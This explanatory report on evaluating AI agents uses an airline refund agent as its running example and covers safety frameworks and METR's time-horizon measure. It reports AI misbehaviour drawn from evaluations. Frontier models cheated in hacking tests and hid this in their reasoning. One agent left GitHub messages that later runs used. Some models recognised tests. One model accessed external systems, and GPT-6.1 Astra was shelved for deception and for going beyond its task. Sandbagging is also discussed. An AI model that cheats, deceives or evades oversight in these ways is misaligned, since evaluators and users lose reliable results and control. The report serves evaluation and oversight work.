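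AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as breaking the rules or leaving the scope of the task to reach the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

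The rates count only detected attempts, so the true figures may be higher. AISI's staff read the records by hand and know of no successful cheating in its published results, so the rates don't imply that its published scores are inflated by the same amount. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training matters as well as ability.

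Evaluators have to look at what the agent did, because asking it whether it cheated is a poor check. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

Testers can also close loopholes in advance. CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access, and in its cyber tests it allows access only for installing software and visiting approved sites. It recommends removing leaked answers from the test environment and adding checks that the agent can't see. It also rewrote its instructions, because some had left out the rule against looking up solutions. If a rule is unstated, a model that ignores it may outscore one that guesses the rule and follows it.

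If the airline tests the agent with last year's emails and a current copy of the booking database, the agent can look up the refund that staff eventually paid instead of working it out. Engineers must therefore restore each booking to the state it was in when the email arrived.

### Agents that recognise the test

Agents sometimes write that they are in a simulation. In the English part of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues noticed at least two cases with Model A and five with Model B, out of 156 tasks each. They did not count cases in the other languages. In one task, an agent invented an identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly.

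These numbers are minimums, since an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognising a test could raise or lower an agent's score. An agent that breaks a rule because it treats the victim as fictional may look worse than it would in real use, while one that behaves well only when observed looks better. AISI has the same difficulty with its July incident, because it can't yet establish when the agent treated its actions as real.

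More realistic tasks and tools reduce the problem. To check how much of it remains, the airline could run the same emails in two versions, one with ordinary names and addresses and one from "Test Customer 14" at an obviously fake address. If the agent breaks more rules in one version, it is reacting to signs of a test. If the results are the same, the agent may still have noticed something that both versions share, so the managers should compare the test results with audits of real refunds after launch.

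### Testing several agents together

IMDA recommends testing agents both individually and as a group, because agents may compete with one another, and one that an attacker has taken over may affect the rest. Suppose the airline has one agent summarise a customer's email, a second calculate the refund and a third pay it. A customer who cancelled their own flight writes that the airline cancelled it. The first agent shortens this to "flight cancelled by airline". The second applies the correct rule to that statement, and the third pays the amount the second calculated. The customer gets the wrong refund, even though each agent would pass a test of its own job.

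Pan and colleagues describe recent experiments in which longer chains of delegation made some groups of agents break authorisation rules more often, though they also completed more tasks. A test that measured only completion would have favoured the longer chains. They also cite a theoretical result that a chain of agents with no new source of information can do worse than a single decision-maker with the same information. The airline should therefore run the same emails through the three agents and through one agent that does the whole job, and compare wrong payments and broken rules. It should also pass the second agent a false summary, as if from the first, to see whether the second agent checks it against the booking.

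Agents can influence one another even when nobody has connected them. In AISI's July incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs found and used them, although AISI had meant to assess each agent separately. Evaluators who want independent runs must remove whatever earlier agents leave behind, including anything outside the test computer.

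### What the report has to record

Readers can judge a test result only if they know how the evaluators obtained it. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading the others' published transcripts. The benchmark's documentation had not clearly specified either setting.

The airline's report should give the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools, the agent's permissions, the limits on time and tokens, and each grader's measured errors. It should also list every task the evaluators excluded and why. They should exclude a faulty task for every version of the agent, including versions that passed it. Otherwise, they could raise a version's score by removing only the tasks it failed.

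Full test records are worth keeping and reading even when the scores look plausible. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records that revealed refusals and tool faults. In a test of ability, an evaluator who sees only the score can mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the configuration that was tested. The UK's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* calls for retesting after new data, a new model release or a change to the processing steps. It also recommends revalidating agents periodically, because they can change through their interactions. Pan and colleagues would also retest after changes to policies, skills or workflows, but would repeat only the affected tests.

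Deciding which tests a change affects takes some care. IMDA added advice on managing changes to its May 2026 framework because a small change can have an outsized effect, especially in a complex system. The airline could use these rules:

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier moves to a new release | All tests of accuracy, consistency, robustness and attacks, plus the staff's review of planted errors |
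| Instructions | New wording for the refund policy | The fixed comparison emails, cases under the changed rule, and attacks |
| Tool | The payment system renames a field | Tool calls, faults, access limits, and complete refunds from email to payment |
| Permission | The limit rises from $200 to $500 | The risk rating, control tests and attacks at the new limit |
| Data or memory | New fare rules | Affected emails, with updated answers, and checks for outdated rules in memory |
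| Other agents | A second agent begins to summarise emails | The whole chain, including a planted false summary |

Changing an agent's permissions requires new tests even if the software stays the same, because a higher limit can attract attackers. Reducing a permission is usually safer, but the agent may look for another way to get the same result, as the hacking agents did when they lost their Python tool.

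Some changes happen without the airline's knowledge, for example when a provider updates a model it hosts. The airline should ask its supplier for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. It could also run its 200 comparison emails through the agent every week. If the number of wrong refunds rises above a preset limit, the agent should go back to drafting refunds for staff until someone finds the cause.

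## Testing what the underlying model could do by itself

The airline's 200 comparison emails would show whether a new version of the model still gets refunds right, but not whether the same model, with other tools and no limits, could break into a bank's computers or carry out AI research without help. Those abilities are part of the model's autonomous capability, which is separate from the autonomy a deployer grants it. Developers of the strongest models test for this capability because one model may run inside thousands of agents, and nobody can foresee all the tools those agents will have. The airline's $200 limit does not restrict a criminal who uses the same model elsewhere.

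Developers also use their models internally, often before anyone else can. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their agents, assessed this internal use in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). The pilot looked at the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents run inside a company without its permission. This can happen while a model is still only used internally, so a test just before public release comes too late.

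### What the developers' frameworks ask

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are frontier safety frameworks, policies in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it tests for, sets thresholds for them and describes how it will respond if a model reaches one. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks for similar policies. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models.

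| Framework | Version | What it covers on autonomy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Automated AI research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) | Published risk reports, some with outside review |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | AI self-improvement | Security controls at the "High" level, no specified response at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Misalignment and automated AI research, as one domain | An internal body must approve the safety case before broad release |
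| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Loss of control | More protections, or no release if the risk is unacceptable |

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that to meet its threshold for automated research, AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers would not be enough. That might not double the rate of progress if experiments still had to wait for computing power.

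Anthropic has changed how it responds to a threshold more than it has changed the threshold itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite relies on published safety goals and on risk reports that quantify the risk from all deployed models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request outside review of these reports and approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, but any company can do that, so this is a much weaker assurance than a promise to pause.

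OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is roughly the point at which a model helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. One sign of "Critical" is that, for several months, new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay, objects that this threshold triggers too late. Seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce nearly three years of progress, which supports the objection. The essay also complains that OpenAI doesn't define a "generation", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator when OpenAI reported on GPT-5.5.

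The latest version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework merges misalignment with automated research, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Combining them makes sense, because a model that can do research unattended has more opportunities to act against its developer's wishes. Before release, a designated internal body must approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The commentary's main criticism is that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

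In the EU Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI addresses the Code and California's law in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document depends on legal thresholds for computing power and may define catastrophic risk differently from OpenAI's own policy, so a model could count as dangerous under one and not the other.

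### What happened when a model reached "Critical"

OpenAI has already had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for cyberattacks, though not for self-improvement. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its latest tests. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the second version of the framework left the responses to Critical capabilities for later, so it offered little guidance on what to do next.

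In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company tightened its models' network access and permissions and began work on another version of the framework.

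On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Because the model reached the highest threshold, OpenAI delayed training and strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before the release, but it still put the model on sale. The safety of that decision depends on those protections, so a buyer who reads that a model is "Critical" needs to ask how the developer tested them.

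### The state laws

The company frameworks served as a foundation for legislation, as GovAI notes. Three US states now have laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
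| New York, RAISE Act | Registration open, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any state.

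Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare a developer's conduct with its promises. But California's law leaves developers to set their own capability thresholds, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework exactly even if its threshold would be reached only after serious harm had become possible. None of the three laws puts a duty on the airline, which only uses a model.

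### How METR calculates a time horizon

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, describes a model's ability by how long tasks take people. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model itself may finish much faster.

METR first assembles tasks, mainly in software engineering and AI research, and has skilled people attempt them. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. METR then runs the model on the same tasks and records where it succeeds. Short tasks usually give many successes and long ones more failures, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. It can be written as

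probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, t ÷ h is 1 and the probability is 50%. The following figures are for an imaginary model with a horizon of 40 hours and b equal to 1:

| Human time for the task | Probability of success |
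|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 91% |
| 10 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 20% |

The same imaginary curve gives an 80% time horizon of ten hours. If success fell off more gradually, with b at 0.5, the 80% horizon would be only two and a half hours, although the 50% horizon would still be 40. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how much work someone could safely leave to them. A 50% horizon of a working week also doesn't guarantee reliability on small jobs. On the first curve, success reaches 99% only for tasks of up to 24 minutes, and the airline wants an error rate below 1%.

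### How far the figures can be trusted

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled every six months or slightly more.

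The tasks are becoming too easy for the models. METR (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model solves nearly all of them, it fails too rarely to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for that length of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the organisation often has to estimate how long people would take on long tasks instead of measuring it.

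In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone could no longer support that conclusion, so METR based it partly on the model's mistakes with nuanced instructions and poor research choices, and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

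Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged.

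The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, which is a problem for using a horizon as a threshold. The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes halting development when the 50% horizon passes two months. Reaching that from a horizon of one working week would take about three doublings, or roughly 11 months at the reported pace. But if the human times are off by a factor of 2.3, the horizon could cross the threshold more than four months earlier or later.

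Most of the tasks have answers that software can check, and training works especially well on such problems. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore also tested work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in these tests models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

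Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam derived the projections from another index of benchmark scores, so the comparison does not directly test METR's measurements. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can be trusted with a week of ordinary work. The gap is less reassuring when judging danger, because a cyberattack either gets into a system or doesn't, which makes it much closer to METR's checkable tasks than to most office work.

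### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A time horizon measures capability, not propensity, which is a model's tendency to do something without being told to, such as deceive its users or exceed its instructions. A model may be able to write convincing fraudulent emails yet never do so unprompted, or it may often try to get around a restriction but lack the skill to succeed.

Capability and propensity need different tests. To measure capability, evaluators give the model generous limits and many attempts, and a single success proves the ability. To measure propensity, they put the model in many situations, including some that tempt it to misbehave, and count how often it does. A low count is hard to interpret because models sometimes recognise tests and may behave better during them. A model could also deliberately underperform on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging,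 so a bad propensity can distort the capability results too.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model's behaviour in general or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

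Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines both kinds of evidence. On misalignment, it first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is very unlikely, citing experience with earlier models, the training process and alignment tests. Finally, it claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in a narrower way, but rates them as only "somewhat likely" to work if the misalignment affected all of the model's behaviour. The limitations it lists include covert capabilities that are stronger than Anthropic believes, sudden changes as models grow, and models recognising tests more often.

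Such an argument is strong if each part could fail without undermining the others, but much weaker if it depends mostly on one part.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that methods like the report's would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

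This October review was one of three that METR published on Anthropic's risk reports in 2026:

| Review | Subject | Access and terms | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Some non-public material | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October | Misalignment in the July models | Anthropic's internal report only, with a right of veto for Anthropic | Risk low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
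| November | Automated research by the July models | Extensive non-public data, with a right for Anthropic to redact | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

For the May review, METR (2026) examined a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own capability tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

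METR had far more material for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study from the same month found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's threshold also describes a doubling, but relative to the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024.

The terms of access affect how much an outside review is worth. Anthropic did not use its veto in October, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. But readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic had vetoed. The terms for the November review addressed part of this problem by allowing METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

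Anthropic has also widened METR's access. According to Akinai (2026), in the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have this access for the October review because Anthropic had engaged them before the announcement.

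Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks better access for outsiders is not enough. Plans for third parties to "verify" or "audit" safety rely on companies making structured, standardised claims that someone could check, which companies don't yet do. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards. Anthropic's report and METR's reviews are a partial step towards this, but where a conclusion depends on redacted data, readers still have to trust the reviewers.

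### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the reasons were that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back with the user (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

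These findings are about propensity. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier despite its Critical cyber capability, because the company believed its safeguards could contain the danger. It held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. This would have made the same tendencies more harmful, since an agent that works alone for longer does more before anyone checks on it.

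The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a commercially important release, but not how sensitive the tests are, because a model that concealed its deception better might have passed. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the risk inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe whether a model stays in the company or goes to users. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

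### How long limited capability can keep the risk low

If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it doesn't matter much whether it would try to. Limited capability was therefore a reasonable basis for METR's finding in October. That basis may hold for a while, because models still make poor choices in open-ended research, and a long unsupervised plan would probably need good judgement as well as technical skill.

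But the finding applies only to the models METR considered. Anthropic's risk reports came out six months apart, in February and August, and if time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in that time. METR's conclusions have already become less reassuring. In May, it considered the risk from automated research very low. By November, it considered the risk from newer models low and thought it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold.

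Capability tests are also becoming less reassuring. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. In June, METR could not find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's capabilities with its hardest tasks. Harder tasks would help, but they take a long time to build, and testing people on them takes weeks or months.

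Unless progress slows, developers therefore won't be able to justify the low rating by their models' limited capabilities for much longer. They will have to rely more on evidence that their models have no dangerous propensities and that their safeguards would stop a model that had them. METR found this kind of evidence inadequate in October.

Until it improves, a low-risk finding needs a date, a list of the models it covers and a statement of which new abilities would invalidate it. The airline should ask its supplier for all three and check whether the finding covers the model version the airline uses.

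## Where the frameworks agree, conflict and leave gaps

The airline's supplier may also claim that its agent follows Singapore's framework or the World Economic Forum's. To judge that claim, the managers need to know what following each framework requires and whether the same word means the same thing in different frameworks.

The table compares four publications on agents. "Required" means the publication uses "must" or makes the item a condition for passing a phase gate. No law enforces any of the four. The Australian Government column covers only AGT.6, the statement on evaluation.

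| Criterion | IMDA | Australian Government (AGT.6) | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | World Economic Forum | Measures named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Required | Four levels of human involvement (IMDA) |
| Risk profile | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Required | Lists of factors, but no scale |
| Permissions | Recommended | Required | Recommended | Required | None |
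| Approval and stopping | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Required | Reviewers' override rate and response time (IMDA) |
| Task success | Recommended | Required | Recommended | Required | Success rate, accuracy, precision and recall (Australia), completion rate and cycle time (Forum) |
| Consistency | Recommended | Required for tools only | Absent | Required | None |
| Predictability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | None |
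| Faults | Recommended | Required for tools only | Recommended | Recommended | None |
| Attacks | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Required | None |
| Several agents together | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Recommended | None |
| Retesting | Recommended | Required | Recommended | Required | None |

None of the four frameworks sets a numeric pass mark for any criterion, and neither does the EU AI Act in its duties for high-risk systems. The Forum requires the most criteria, eight of the eleven, but organisations choose their own thresholds, so its column makes the requirements look stricter than they are.

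Some cells depend on small differences in wording. Under AGT.6, agencies must test agents for robustness, but adversarial testing is only one of the methods they "can" use. They must check that tools respond consistently and recover from faults, but they don't have to check this for the agent itself. AGT.6 covers an agent's interaction with tools, its environment and memory, but not with other agents. The kill switch isn't in AGT.6 because it is in the design criteria of the same guidance.

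The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts, but they don't recommend measuring how often this happens. They do recommend best-of-N sampling, in which testers run the same prompt several times and keep the best answer. This helps testers find out what an agent can do at its best, but it hides inconsistency.

### Common ground and reusable evidence

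The four publications agree that agents should have only the permissions they need, people should control irreversible actions, testers should try to attack the agents, and records should show what the agents did.

This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent conclusions would be, because the publications draw on one another and on the same sources. IMDA took its distinction between action-space and autonomy from the World Economic Forum's 2025 paper, and the Forum's playbook cites IMDA's framework. IMDA and the cyber agencies both refer readers to OWASP's work on threats. None of the four publications includes data showing that organisations that follow its advice have fewer incidents.

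They also disagree about whether a person must approve irreversible actions. The cyber agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand. The Forum accepts checks by software with fixed rules when there are too many actions for people to review. IMDA lists sending communications and making payments among the irreversible actions that need a person's approval. Read literally, this would cover every email and refund the airline's agent sends. But IMDA also describes a level of autonomy at which only payments above a set amount need approval, which is how the airline's agent works with its $200 limit. IMDA's guidance could therefore be used to argue for or against that limit.

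Even so, an organisation can use much of its evidence more than once:

| Evidence from the airline's tests | Where the airline can reuse it | What it may have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests sent with the agent's credentials | IMDA's tests of disallowed actions, AGT.6's check on access controls, the Forum's second gate | For the cyber agencies, proof that the system checks permission again at every request |
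| Trials of the stop function | The Forum's second gate, Australia's design criteria, Article 14 of the AI Act for a high-risk system | For Article 14, evidence that supervisors understand the system's limits and are aware of automation bias |
| Records of attacks by skilled testers | The cyber agencies' red teaming, AGT.6's robustness testing | For AGT.6, tests for leaks and misuse of personal data, and for the Forum, the exact version tested |
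| Logs matched against payment records | All four publications | For the Forum, the information the agent used and who approved each action with serious consequences |

The Forum designed its authorisation profile with this kind of reuse in mind. Organisations can use its sections to document compliance with Article 14, and can fit the profile into their work under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The profile is a good place to collect evidence, but completing it doesn't show that the agent would satisfy another framework.

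Test records are easier to use across frameworks than risk ratings. Each organisation chooses its own tiers, so "medium risk" can mean different things under different frameworks, while a log of 500 attempted attacks contains the same information under all of them.

### Robustness and autonomy have several meanings

Suppose the airline's agent copes well with typos and with a booking system that fails to respond, but obeys instructions that a fraudster hides in an email. Rabanser and colleagues would give it a high robustness score, because their measure excludes attacks. It would also do well on robustness as IMDA uses the word, to mean how the agent responds to errors and edge cases. It would fail under the Australian Government's test method, which is about adversarial situations.

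AGT.6 isn't consistent either, since its criterion on unexpected inputs could also include typos. That criterion also covers explainability, success rates, access controls and how well the system scales, so a supplier that reports meeting it has said little about any one of these. The airline should ask for separate results for harmless variation, faults and attacks, whatever the supplier calls them.

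The frameworks also use "autonomy" differently. IMDA and the Forum keep it separate from an agent's tools and permissions. The cyber agencies recommend testing agents at different levels of autonomy, and they count changes in tools, models and access to resources such as web search as part of that variation. An agent that gains a web browser could therefore move to a higher level in the cyber agencies' tests but stay at the same level on IMDA's scale.

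Model developers often use "autonomy" to mean what a model could do alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, includes both meanings in its description of ChatGPT Agent. It places the product at levels 2 to 4 on the scale of user roles, from collaborator to approver, and reports that OpenAI tested it for "autonomy", alongside its ability to carry out cyberattacks and its potential for helping someone make weapons. The levels describe how the user and the agent share the work, while OpenAI's test concerns dangerous abilities. The airline couldn't tell from a good result on that test how often the agent asks for approval.

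### Confidence scores and human reviewers

Predictability is the clearest gap in the table, because the frameworks rely on agents to express uncertainty but include no check of whether agents do so accurately. IMDA suggests including a confidence score in requests for approval. The cyber agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to people. The Forum wants supervisors to understand an agent's uncertainty signals and suggests using them to decide what people review.

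All of this works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Tests of coding agents have shown that an agent's confidence can be no better than guessing at identifying its failures. If the airline's agent reports 95% confidence in a wrong refund, showing the score to a reviewer could make the mistake harder to catch. Before using such scores, the airline should compare them with the outcomes of its test emails, which takes little extra work because it will already have those outcomes.

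The frameworks partly cover how to check human reviewers. IMDA's measures, override rate and response time, are hard to interpret, but the Forum also recommends regular exercises with cases whose correct answers are known, which is close to planting errors in the review queue. It suggests rotating the people who approve actions and setting escalation time limits that match the agent's speed. The cyber agencies add a useful test of whether the agent can get around human review.

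But the Forum doesn't make the exercises a condition for release. Its second gate requires a working supervision process and practised escalation, but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could therefore pass the gate even if its supervisors rarely notice errors.

### Agents from outside providers

IMDA gives the most practical advice on buying an agent. It says the contract should settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. The buyer should ask what the agent can do, how it handles data, and whether it offers features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If these are missing, the buyer can build alternatives or limit how it uses the agent, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

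By default, MSD, the pharmaceutical company, lets an agent built into a supplier's software act only within that supplier's products. According to IMDA, suppliers test their agents in their own products but may not have tested every action that crosses into another company's. The restriction works even when MSD can't see the supplier's test results. It would not work for the airline, whose agent has to connect the inbox, the booking database and the payment system to be useful.

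The cyber agencies recommend a registry of trusted outside components and a list of approved tools and versions, which helps the airline know what it is running. Neither the agencies nor IMDA specify which test results a supplier must hand over, how many runs the results must be based on, or who should do the testing. The airline would have to write these requirements into its contract with the supplier.

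### Agents that deal with other organisations' agents

Agents within one company can conflict with each other. In IMDA's example, a customer-service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while an agent responsible for protecting revenue blocks refunds above a threshold. The company's managers can resolve this because they control both agents.

The World Economic Forum also has a rule that when one agent calls another, the agent receiving the request may do only what both have permission to do. If a customer-service agent with a $100 limit calls a refund agent with a $200 limit, it can obtain at most $100. An evaluator can test this by having the customer-service agent ask for $150.

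The rule is much harder to apply between companies. A customer's agent might accept a travel voucher from the airline's agent despite being told to accept only cash. The airline can't inspect the customer's instructions, and the two sides may disagree about whether they have a deal. The Forum describes a similar problem between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and acknowledges that its playbook has no general method for resolving such conflicts. IMDA also warns that competing companies' pricing agents could settle on higher prices without anyone telling them to collude. Testing each company's agent separately might not reveal this.

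Often the airline wouldn't know it was dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Six agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from.

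The airline can still test its agent against simulated customer agents, including some that repeat a refused request hundreds of times or claim authority they don't have. Such tests would show whether the airline's own limits hold, but not how every agent its customers might use will behave.

### From a model's results to a deployment decision

The AI Agent Index and the World Economic Forum both say that evaluating the model isn't enough, but neither explains how an organisation should use the model's evaluation results when deciding about a particular agent.

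Those results matter because almost all of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Evaluators can therefore learn about many products by studying a few models.

A sensible rule would treat good and bad results differently. If a model often obeys instructions hidden in outside content, the airline has reason to reject it or restrict its tools before spending weeks on tests. If the model resists them well, the airline still has to test attacks on its own agent, because the weakness could be in the memory, tools or payment system.

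The airline also needs a rule for new findings about a model it already uses. IMDA's suggested triggers for a review include model updates, changed tools, declining performance and new regulations. The Forum's triggers include incidents and changes in the agent's scope, tools or authority. Neither list includes a newly published weakness in a model that hasn't changed. Someone at the airline should follow the developer's announcements and outside research, and decide which tests to repeat when a relevant weakness appears.

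### The case for leaving thresholds to each sector

The lack of pass marks is reasonable because the acceptable error rate depends on what the agent does. An error rate of 1% might be acceptable for an agent that sorts lost-property emails but intolerable for one that adjusts medication. IMDA lists tolerance of error as a risk factor for this reason, and the Forum leaves subject specialists to define acceptable performance. A central body setting one pass mark for every sector would have to make it either too lenient to protect people or so strict that it blocked harmless uses.

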